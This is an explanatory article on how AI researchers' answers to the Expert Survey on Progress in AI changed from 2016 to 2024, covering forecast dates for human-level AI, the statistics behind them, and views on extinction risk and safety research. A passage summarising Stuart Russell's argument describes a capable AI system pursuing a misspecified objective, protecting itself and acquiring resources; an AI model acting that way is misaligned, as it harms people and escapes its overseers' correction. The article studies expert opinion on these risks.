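# How AI Researchers' Survey Answers Have Changed Since 2016, and Why

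## The surveys and how their answers become a forecast

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire for researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it with various collaborators in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when AI will outperform human workers and how good or bad that will be for humanity, and they say how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Most questions stay the same from wave to wave, which makes the series the longest-running record of how expert opinion on these matters has changed.

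The survey team uses the answers to calculate its best-known result, the year by which there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning roughly that machines can do everything better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this year was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave. The forecast moved only one year earlier over the six years between the first two of these waves, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months or so.

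The 2047 forecast is calculated from the answers of 1,714 people. Only 738 people took part in 2022, so most of the 1,714 had not taken part that year. Researchers may still have abruptly changed their minds.

### Who answered, and when

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, which surveyed everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS (then abbreviated NIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey that a partly overlapping team ran in 2019, outside the ESPAI series. It was sent to researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the same conferences.

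| Survey | Dates | Authors in the sample | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate | Answers to the HLMI question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (ESPAI) | May 3 to June 28, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 259, before data cleaning |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | September 16 to October 13, 2019; corrected version March 10 to 14, 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 289 |
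| 2022 (ESPAI) | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | About 4,300, judging by the response rate | 738 | 17% | 461 |
| 2023 (ESPAI) | October 11 to 24, 2023, after announcement emails from October 5 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, 2022 | 20,066, of which 18,459 reached a working address | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 |

The 2019 survey needed a corrected version because a technical error had dropped questions for part of the sample. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to only half of the eligible authors because it was sharing the email list with another survey.

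The last column matters more than the headline counts. To keep the questionnaire short, the survey team gives each person a random subset of the questions, so each forecast is based on far fewer people than took the survey. The 2016 HLMI date is based on answers from at most 259 people.

The pool of authors changed even where the conferences stayed the same. The 2016 survey went to all 1,634 authors from 2015 whom the team could contact. Half of the 2021 authors came to about 4,300, which suggests a full list of more than 8,000. The people invited in 2016 could make up at most about a fifth of that list.

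AI Impacts' 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to opt in or out. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes a payment test, in which the team drew two random pilot groups of 1,003 authors and offered $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then extended the offer to everyone.

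On July 30, 2025, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 wave should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Three months later, they were still "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 1,580 respondents had published at top AI venues, and they answered a questionnaire that Grace describes as almost identical to the earlier ones. One addition was a link through which people who declined could explain why. Twelve did, out of what Grace calls tens of thousands. If that phrase is literal, the response rate was around 8% or lower, roughly half that of 2023. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though that description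 fits the 2023 wave better. The published comparison by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues covers 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### What the respondents forecast

In the questionnaire, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to judge whether the machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. They are also asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which presumably excludes a world war.

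The 2016 team adapted this standard from an earlier survey, which only required the machine to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2016 standard is harder to meet, so it should, other things equal, produce later dates.

Some respondents get a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when this is true of every occupation. Before answering, these respondents forecast the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name one they expect to be among the last automated. In every wave from 2016 to 2023, the FAOL date was more than sixty years after the HLMI date, even though the two events look nearly the same.

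In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about a different target, "human-level" machine intelligence, which they defined as machines collectively performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition drops the requirement that machines be cheaper than human workers, and it lets them fall short on the hardest tasks, up to almost a tenth of the total. Their 50% year was 2060, the same as in the 2022 ESPAI wave, but the two forecasts are for different events.

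The surveys also ask for dates in two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents state how many years will pass before HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. Under the fixed-years framing, they state the probability that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones the last horizon is 50 years; the 40 was a mistake in an early survey, and the team kept it for consistency. In 2022 and 2023, a random half of respondents got each framing and kept it throughout.

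In every wave, respondents have given later dates under the fixed-years framing, although both framings would produce points on the same curve for someone with a settled probability for every future year. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two to get the published year, and later waves did the same.

### From three answers to one curve

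Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team first cleans these answers by discarding incomplete sets and sets in which the probability of HLMI falls over time, which is impossible. If someone typed a calendar year such as "2033" instead of a number of years, the team subtracts the survey year.

The team then turns the three points into a cumulative distribution function, a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. It assumes that each person's curve belongs to the gamma family, a common choice for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and its form depends on two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale θ, measured in years. The probability density at *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/θ). A computer searches for the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared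 gaps between the curve and the three stated points. The fit is rarely exact because there are three points and only two parameters.

Suppose a researcher answers 8 years for a 10% chance, 25 years for 50% and 58 years for 90%. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 15 years passes within half a percentage point of all three. The curve also gives values the researcher never stated, such as a 75% chance within 40 years.

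Suppose a second researcher, in the fixed-years half, gives probabilities of 6% for 10 years, 12% for 20 and 23% for 40. A curve with shape 1 and scale 150 years fits these answers equally closely. It reaches 50% after about 104 years, far beyond the 40 years in the question, so this person's 50% year depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

To make the aggregate forecast, the team averages the probabilities from everyone's curves at each year. For these two researchers, the average is 49% at 40 years and reaches 50% at about 41 years, while the midpoint between their individual 50% years is about 65 years. The aggregate 50% year is therefore not the same as the typical respondent's 50% year, and confident early forecasters make it much earlier.

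The same arithmetic limits the influence of people who answer "never". For the 2023 data, the team replaced that answer with 100 million years, which gives a curve that stays close to zero for any date of interest. Each such person can lower the average by at most one person's share. For the 2022 data, the team instead used the largest number any other respondent gave.

Published charts show a 95% confidence band around the aggregate curve. The team calculates the band by randomly resampling the respondents many times and recomputing the curve each time. The band shows uncertainty about the average forecast. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, although individual forecasts remained spread over many decades.

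Zhang and colleagues instead take the median *k* and the median θ across respondents and draw a single curve from them. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents another approach, Tom Adamczewski's reworking of the 2023 answers with open-source code.

### Why the date can move

If the 50% year changes from one wave to the next, one explanation is that researchers revised their beliefs, because of new AI systems or for some other reason. Most readers interpret the change this way.

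The forecast may also have changed because different people answered. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each wave surveys a fresh sample instead of following the same people. If the newer sample includes more people who always expected HLMI early, the forecast date moves earlier even if nobody has changed their mind. Random differences between samples also shift the date, especially with only a few hundred answers. Asking the same people twice avoids this. Zhang and colleagues did so with 49 of the 2016 respondents, though such a small group has its own problems.

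The question may have differed between surveys, as the definition did in 2019. The ESPAI waves are much more alike, but AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one.

Forecasts can also differ because they were calculated differently. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2016 answers through their own procedure and got a 50% year of 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year difference came from the same answers, and it is three times the shift between 2016 and 2022.

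These causes can operate together and offset each other. For example, the HLMI date stayed about the same from 2016 to 2022, which could reflect stable opinion or opposite changes of similar size.

The passage of time also complicates comparisons between surveys, because respondents answer in years from now. The 2016 forecast put HLMI 45 years away, the 2022 forecast about 38 and the 2023 forecast 24. Six years of the seven-year drop between 2016 and 2022 are just the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. If respondents in 2022 had still said "45 years", the date would have moved later, to 2067. The same applies to the fixed-years framing. "Within 10 years" meant by 2026 to a respondent in 2016 and by 2033 to one in 2023, so a person whose views had not changed should have given a higher probability in 2023.

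Calendar dates measure a change of mind better, but even they should move slightly later as years pass without HLMI. Someone who in 2016 gave HLMI some chance of arriving by 2022 has to move that probability to later years when it doesn't arrive. For the first researcher in the example above, six years without HLMI would make the 50% date about a year and a half later. If that researcher gave the same date in 2022 as in 2016, they would be expecting HLMI slightly sooner than their earlier forecast implied.

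## How forecasts of human-level AI changed between surveys

The years 2061, 2060 and 2047 are the 50% dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues also calculate the 10% dates for HLMI, and the 10% and 50% dates for full automation of labor (FAOL). The table shows all four sets, with the number of years from the survey in parentheses.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) |
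| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 (122 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts include answers that the team later removed when cleaning the data. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 FAOL forecast as 2138 in their table and 2136 in their text. The 2136 figure may be rounded, since it is exactly 120 years after the survey. The two-year difference matters little for a forecast that far away.

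Only the 50% year for HLMI stayed flat from 2016 to 2022 and then moved earlier, by 13 years in the 2023 survey. The 50% year for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it said the expected time to human-level performance had dropped "1-5 decades", a range that covers both changes since 2022. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% year for FAOL moved 22 years earlier, and the 10% year moved one year later.

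The two 2023 drops look more alike as percentages of the wait from the survey date. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. FAOL moved almost four times as many calendar years as HLMI, but it had also started almost four times as far away. Between 2016 and 2022, the two waits had moved in opposite directions. The HLMI wait shrank by seven years, six of which were the time between the surveys, while the FAOL wait grew by twenty.

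### Why the 10% year for HLMI got later

The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and the 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The years that passed without HLMI explain most of why researchers seemed to become more doubtful about the near term while becoming more optimistic about the long term.

A gamma curve with a shape of about 1.24 and a scale of about 49 years passes through the two 2016 points, a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years and a 50% chance after 45. It gives roughly a 6% chance of HLMI arriving in the first six years. Someone who held this forecast in 2016 and learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2022 would remove that 6% and scale up the rest of the curve so that it totals 100%. Their new 10% year would be 2029 or 2030, and their new 50% year about 2064.

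The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025, and the 2022 respondents gave the same chance by 2029. That shift doesn't require a change of opinion, because the 2016 forecast curve, carried forward to 2022, also gives 2029. The 2022 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, about four years earlier than the 2016 curve implies. Carried forward to 2023, that curve gives a 10% chance by about 2030 and a 50% chance by about 2065. The 2023 respondents answered 2027 and 2047. Their 10% date was therefore later than the 2016 respondents' date, but about three years earlier than it would have been if opinion hadn't changed since 2016.

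This calculation is rough because the real aggregate is an average of many people's curves. Updating each respondent's curve before averaging would make the expected dates somewhat earlier and the shifts since 2016 a little smaller, but the 18-year gap in the 50% year would still be large.

### Testing the drop between 2022 and 2023

Two samples from a population whose views had not changed would still give somewhat different dates, so Grace and colleagues tested whether the difference between 2022 and 2023 was larger than chance would produce. They used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, because a single 100-million-year entry for "never" would dominate an ordinary average.

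To get a trimmed mean, a statistician sorts the answers, drops a fixed share at each end (20% is the usual choice) and averages the rest. Yuen's test then divides the difference between the two trimmed means, M₁ and M₂, by an estimate of its standard error:

T = (M₁ − M₂) / √(d₁ + d₂), where d = (n − 1)s² / (h(h − 1)) for each sample.

*n* is the number of answers in the sample and *h* is the number left after trimming. To calculate the variance *s*², the statistician replaces each trimmed value with the nearest remaining value and uses the full set, so that extreme answers still count but have less influence. In the bootstrap version, which the team used, a computer shifts both samples to the same trimmed mean, so that no true difference remains. It then draws many random resamples and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of these T values at least as far from zero as the T from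 the original samples.

Between the two waves, the trimmed mean of the forecast wait until HLMI is 50% likely fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4, p = 0.0001). For FAOL, it fell by 37.5 years (confidence interval 13 to 62, p = 0.005). The FAOL interval is much wider because only 202 people answered that question in 2022, and their answers ranged over centuries.

The test compares the number of years from each survey to the forecast date. The midpoints of the two fielding periods are about 15 months apart, so a little over one year of each drop is just elapsed time. Even at the low end of the interval, the HLMI forecast moved about six calendar years earlier, several times the total change between 2016 and 2022.

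The test covers only people who got the fixed-probabilities framing (875 for HLMI in 2023), presumably because the fixed-years group's 50% years depend so heavily on the fitted curve. The fixed-years answers also moved earlier. In 2023 their aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. Grace and colleagues note that 34 years is still shorter than the 2022 forecast for both groups combined, which they give as 37 years (subtracting the calendar years gives 38). Since the fixed-years group always gives later dates, its own 2022 figure must have been above 37.

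No published statistical test covers the comparisons with 2016, and their samples are smaller. If the 2016 answers were about as spread out as the later ones, the margin of error for a change from 2016 to 2022 would be 50% wider than for a change from 2022 to 2023, or about 7 years either way for HLMI and 38 for FAOL. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, which is well within that margin. The HLMI date appears not to have changed over the same period, but it could have shifted several years in either direction. The evidence for a large drop in the forecasts after 2022 is much stronger than the evidence that they were stable before then.

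The subtitle of the 2024 results includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecasts have not gone back to their 2022 level. The 2023 wave is still the usual reference point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, cites 2047 and the 13-year shift as the survey's result. It calls 2047 the "median estimate", as is common, but 2047 is the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 50%, not the median respondent's 50% year.

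### Forecasts that moved less

HLMI and FAOL are the most distant events in the questionnaire. Respondents also forecast when specific milestones would become feasible, such as folding laundry as well as a clothing store employee or proving publishable mathematical theorems. A milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2023 questionnaire had 39 milestones, 32 of which were also in the 2022 questionnaire, and each respondent forecast four of them.

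Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year across the 32 shared milestones. It moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. The shifts had a standard deviation of 2.0 years, which implies a standard error of about 0.35 years, though Grace and colleagues report 0.18. With either figure, the average shift is probably real but small.

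The milestones moved less than HLMI partly because they were closer to begin with. In 2023, all but six of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so most of them could not have moved thirteen years, as HLMI did. But the milestones also moved less in proportion. If respondents in 2023 had cut every wait by 37%, as they did for HLMI, a milestone with a 50% year of 2032 in the 2022 survey would have moved to about 2029. The average shift of one year takes it only to 2031. Much of the change in the HLMI date therefore seems to come from what respondents expected to happen between AI that can do the listed tasks and AI that can do everything.

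Yuen's test gives a similar result for individual milestones. Seven of the 32 had significantly shorter waits in 2023 at the 5% level, and none had a significantly longer one. If opinion had not changed, one or two significant differences would be expected by chance. After the 15 months between the surveys are subtracted, however, only the largest shift, about six years for writing a bestselling novel or story, has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The test had little power to detect small shifts. If the 2022 respondents also forecast four tasks each, at most about 90 of them answered for each milestone, and only half of those saw the question framing that the test covers.

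The forecasts for whole occupations fall in between, with larger shifts for the more distant ones. In the fixed-probabilities group, the wait for full automation fell by about 22 years for AI researchers (with an interval from 9 to 35), 6 years for surgeons and 3.5 years for retail salespeople. It hardly changed for truck drivers, although the combined forecast from both framings moved earlier for all four occupations. For the occupation that each respondent named as among the last to be automated, the wait fell by about 32 years, with an interval from 4.5 to 59.

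Most near-term forecasts moved later after 2016. Grace and colleagues found later predictions for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with the first wave. The predicted dates for automating surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Some of these delays may not reflect growing pessimism, because respondents cannot forecast a date that has already passed. If the 2016 respondents expected a task by 2020, a 2023 respondent who thinks AI can already do it will answer "zero years", which becomes 2023, and the prediction appears to have slipped by three years. The team kept all the 2016 tasks, whether or not its members thought AI had already achieved them, so some of the 15 may have moved later for this reason. Respondents in 2016 may have expected other tasks too soon.

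In every wave, most respondents felt that progress in their area of AI was accelerating, but the share was no higher in 2023, when the forecast put HLMI 24 years away, than in 2016, when it was 45 years away. Each survey asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of the respondent's time working in the area. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. These answers depend on when each person entered the field, and the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so the question is poorly suited to measuring a change over one year.

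Expectations about what follows HLMI were even steadier, although researchers came to expect HLMI itself much sooner. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%, while the chance within thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 2023.

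### What a repeat survey can establish

AI Impacts asks the same kind of author nearly the same questions in every wave, with occasional small edits to the task descriptions. A clearly different result therefore means that the average answer among respondents has changed. Yuen's test supports that conclusion for HLMI and FAOL between 2022 and 2023. However, the test only rules out chance in who happened to answer, and it assumes that respondents are a random sample of their field, although about five in six of the people invited did not take part.

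The comparison cannot show that any particular researcher changed their mind. The 2022 aggregate forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at around 35%, judging by the years in which it reached 10% and 50%, and the 2023 aggregate put it at 50%. Every researcher might have raised their own probability by 15 percentage points. About a quarter might have become nearly certain of HLMI by 2047 while the rest kept the same forecasts. Or nobody might have changed their forecast, and newcomers who were already nearly certain might have replaced a quarter of the 2022 respondents. Any of these would produce an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance by about 2047.

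Forecasts could have shifted within a single month or gradually over the fourteen months between the two surveys. The 2022 forecasts could also have been unusually late by chance, which would exaggerate the drop. The interval for the HLMI drop accounts for some of this chance variation, and at its low end the drop is about half the published 13 years.

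## How answers on catastrophic risk and safety research changed

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but they did not rate HLMI as more dangerous. In both surveys the median respondent gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Support for more AI safety research barely changed between the two surveys, after rising by 19 percentage points from 2016 to 2022, when the HLMI forecast stayed almost the same. The subtitle of the 2024 results includes the word "unsafe", which suggests that worry had not faded a year later.

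### The long-run effect of HLMI

AI Impacts has asked one question about risk in every wave since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five possible overall impacts on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to the extremely good outcome and 5% to the extremely bad one. The table shows the later answers from 373 people in 2019, 559 in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The 2019 figures are from Zhang and colleagues' survey, and the 2022 figures are from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

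| Outcome | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The 2% in 2019 is only weak evidence that concern fell. Zhang and colleagues also gave each person's answers a single score, counting "on balance good" as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0 (the extremes presumably count as 2 and −2). The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Most of the 2019 respondents saw the looser definition of "human-level" AI, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of the recontacted 2016 respondents, who saw the original definition.

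Applying the same scoring to the means in the table gives about 0.29 for 2022 and 0.39 for 2023. The average outlook was about half as positive in 2022 as in 2019, and it recovered a little in 2023. Most of the lost optimism was at the top of the scale, where the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in both 2016 and 2019 to 10% in 2022. ChatGPT cannot have caused that drop, because the 2022 survey closed on August 3, almost four months before OpenAI released it.

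The median for the extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0%, and the median would have doubled if another 2% or so had chosen 10%. In 2023, 42% gave less than 5%.

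A standard error shows whether a change like this is larger than chance would produce. For two shares p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The standard error of the difference between 48% of 559 people and 38% of 2,704 is 2.3 percentage points. The ten-point fall is about 4.3 times as large, and a difference of more than about two standard errors rarely arises by chance. Like Yuen's test, this calculation assumes random samples.

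Grace and colleagues describe the change in the means as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes, good and bad. The mean for the extremely bad outcome fell by five points, and the mean for the extremely good outcome by only one. Most of those points went to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral".

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

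### Direct questions about extinction

"Extremely bad" could cover many outcomes besides extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts added two direct questions and asked each respondent at most one of them. The general question was how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control question was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. In 2023 some respondents got a third version, the general question limited to the next 100 years.

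| Version | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Neither median fell. Grace and colleagues show the 2022 means as bars in a chart, without numbers, and their text reports a decline in the mean for the long-run question but not for these two. The 2022 groups were also too small for a reliable check. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible when the median is 5% and the mean 16%, the standard error of a change in the general question's mean would be about 2.2 points, so a five-point fall like the one in the long-run question would be barely distinguishable from chance.

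In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability was higher for extinction from a failure to control AI than for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the gap could have been noise, since different people answered each version, or that respondents may have judged the more specific story more likely because it was easier to picture, a tendency psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. The gap appeared again in 2023 with far larger groups, which is evidence against noise, but the medians of 5% and 10% make it look larger than it was. That year, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general version and 51% did on the loss-of-control version, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. The medians were 5% and 10% only because one share was just below half and the other just above.

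Answers to the direct questions also make it unclear how much of the fall on the long-run question reflects a drop in concern. Every 2023 respondent was assigned the long-run question and one of the direct versions. The mean answer was 9% on the long-run question and between 14% and 19% on the direct versions, even though "extremely bad" should include extinction. This is possibly because the long-run question makes people divide 100% among five outcomes, while a direct question has a single blank. The 2023 means for the direct questions are close to the 14% mean for the long-run question in 2022. Researchers may have become less worried, or they may have divided the 100% differently.

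It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace notes that the questions don't separate extinction from severe disempowerment, and that some people wrote in other risks. She says that, anecdotally, AI researchers seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

### Support for safety research

The AI Impacts questionnaire defines AI safety research as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what they can do. Its examples include making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. Respondents then say how much society should prioritize this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized".

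| Answer | 2016 (167 people) | 2022 (263) | 2023 (1,329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

The share who chose "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. (AI Impacts originally gave 69% for 2022, probably because of rounding.) The rise from 49% to 68% is about 3.9 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even though only 167 people answered in 2016. The rise from 68% to 70% is about 0.6 standard errors, and the true change could be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of eight.

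The whole increase after 2016 was in the share of respondents answering "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%. The share answering "more" stayed at 35%, and the share answering "about the same" fell by nearly 19 points. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems, but it made no significant difference to the answers.

Respondents compare their ideal level of safety research with the current level, so their answers could change even if their ideal did not. If society already did more safety research in 2022 than in 2016, someone whose ideal had stayed the same would be less likely to ask for more. In that case, the rise from 49% to 68% understates how far opinion moved.

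Support for safety research did not amount to support for a slowdown. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 people which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, but the 2023 question asked what would make people most optimistic, not what they favored, and it had no option to stop.

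### Russell's account of the alignment problem

AI Impacts gave other respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a highly capable AI system will be very good at making decisions that achieve its objective, but that objective may not match human values, which are hard to specify. If the objective depends on only some of the variables that the system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system that runs a factory and is scored only on output and cost may pollute without limit. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." A capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task.

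Respondents then say how important the problem is, how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it is to work on it today compared with those other problems.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 58% | 54% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 57% | 57% |
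| More or much more valuable to work on today | 27% | 31% |
| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 40% | 30% |

Respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 did. As with safety research, opinion changed well before the predicted date of HLMI did.

The changes between 2022 and 2023 were mixed. Fewer people put the problem among the field's most important, but fewer also dismissed it as unreal or unimportant (14%, down from 18%), and more chose the middle answer, "moderately important". The share who considered work on it today less valuable than other work fell by ten points. That fall is about three standard errors if about 260 people answered these questions in 2022, roughly as many as answered the safety question.

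Even so, in 2023 31% of respondents considered work on the problem today more valuable than work on other problems and 30% considered it less valuable, although most thought the problem very important and unusually hard. Someone who expects highly advanced AI in several decades could reasonably think the problem important and hard but no more valuable to work on now, since later researchers may know better what to work on. If that explains the answers, shorter timelines should make work today seem more valuable, and the 2023 answers did move in that direction.

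This also fits with 70% of respondents wanting more safety research. Respondents compared safety research with its current level, not with other AI problems, and the question covered far more than Russell's argument.

### Why earlier dates did not bring higher risk estimates

Researchers' concern about AI grew mostly before 2022, when the HLMI date hardly moved, and little afterward, when the date moved much earlier. This suggests that they weren't worried mainly because they expected AI soon.

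The wording of the long-run question offers a partial explanation. Respondents assume that HLMI exists, so their estimate of its danger need not depend on when it arrives. It should depend more on what they expect to happen around and after its arrival, and those expectations hardly changed. One question describes an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 51% of respondents gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, compared with 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. In both of the last two waves, 57% called Russell's problem harder than other problems.

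The date could still matter to someone who thinks humanity needs time to prepare. Suppose a researcher believes that every thirty years of preparation halves the risk, and puts the risk at 5% when HLMI is 38 years away. If HLMI is only 24 years away, the estimate should rise to about 7%, but someone who answers in round numbers might well still write 5%. A modest effect could therefore exist without moving the median. It cannot explain why the mean fell, because it should have raised the mean.

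Part of the fall may be due to people dropping out of the 2022 survey. That year, 738 people started and 559 (76%) answered the long-run question, compared with 97% in 2023. If the people who left early in 2022 were less worried about AI than those who stayed, the 2022 figures were too high. For example, if 24% of those who left would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, half the rate among those who answered, the 2022 share would have been 42% instead of 48%, and more than half of the fall to 38% would disappear. AI Impacts argues that dropout barely affected the results, but its argument relies on the high completion rate in 2023, and nobody has shown what the people who left in 2022 thought.

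The mix of respondents could also matter through how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, people who had thought about these a lot gave a median of 9% on the direct extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought about them little, so a survey wave with more of the first group would produce higher estimates. One of Grace and colleagues' tables shows a much bigger contrast, with 71% of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That figure is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, in which the median for people who had thought more is 5%.

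Answers to one survey question don't support another possible explanation, that some researchers played down the danger in reaction to the publicity around two widely signed letters about AI risk in 2023. Such a backlash should have raised the share of respondents who attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, but that share was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023.

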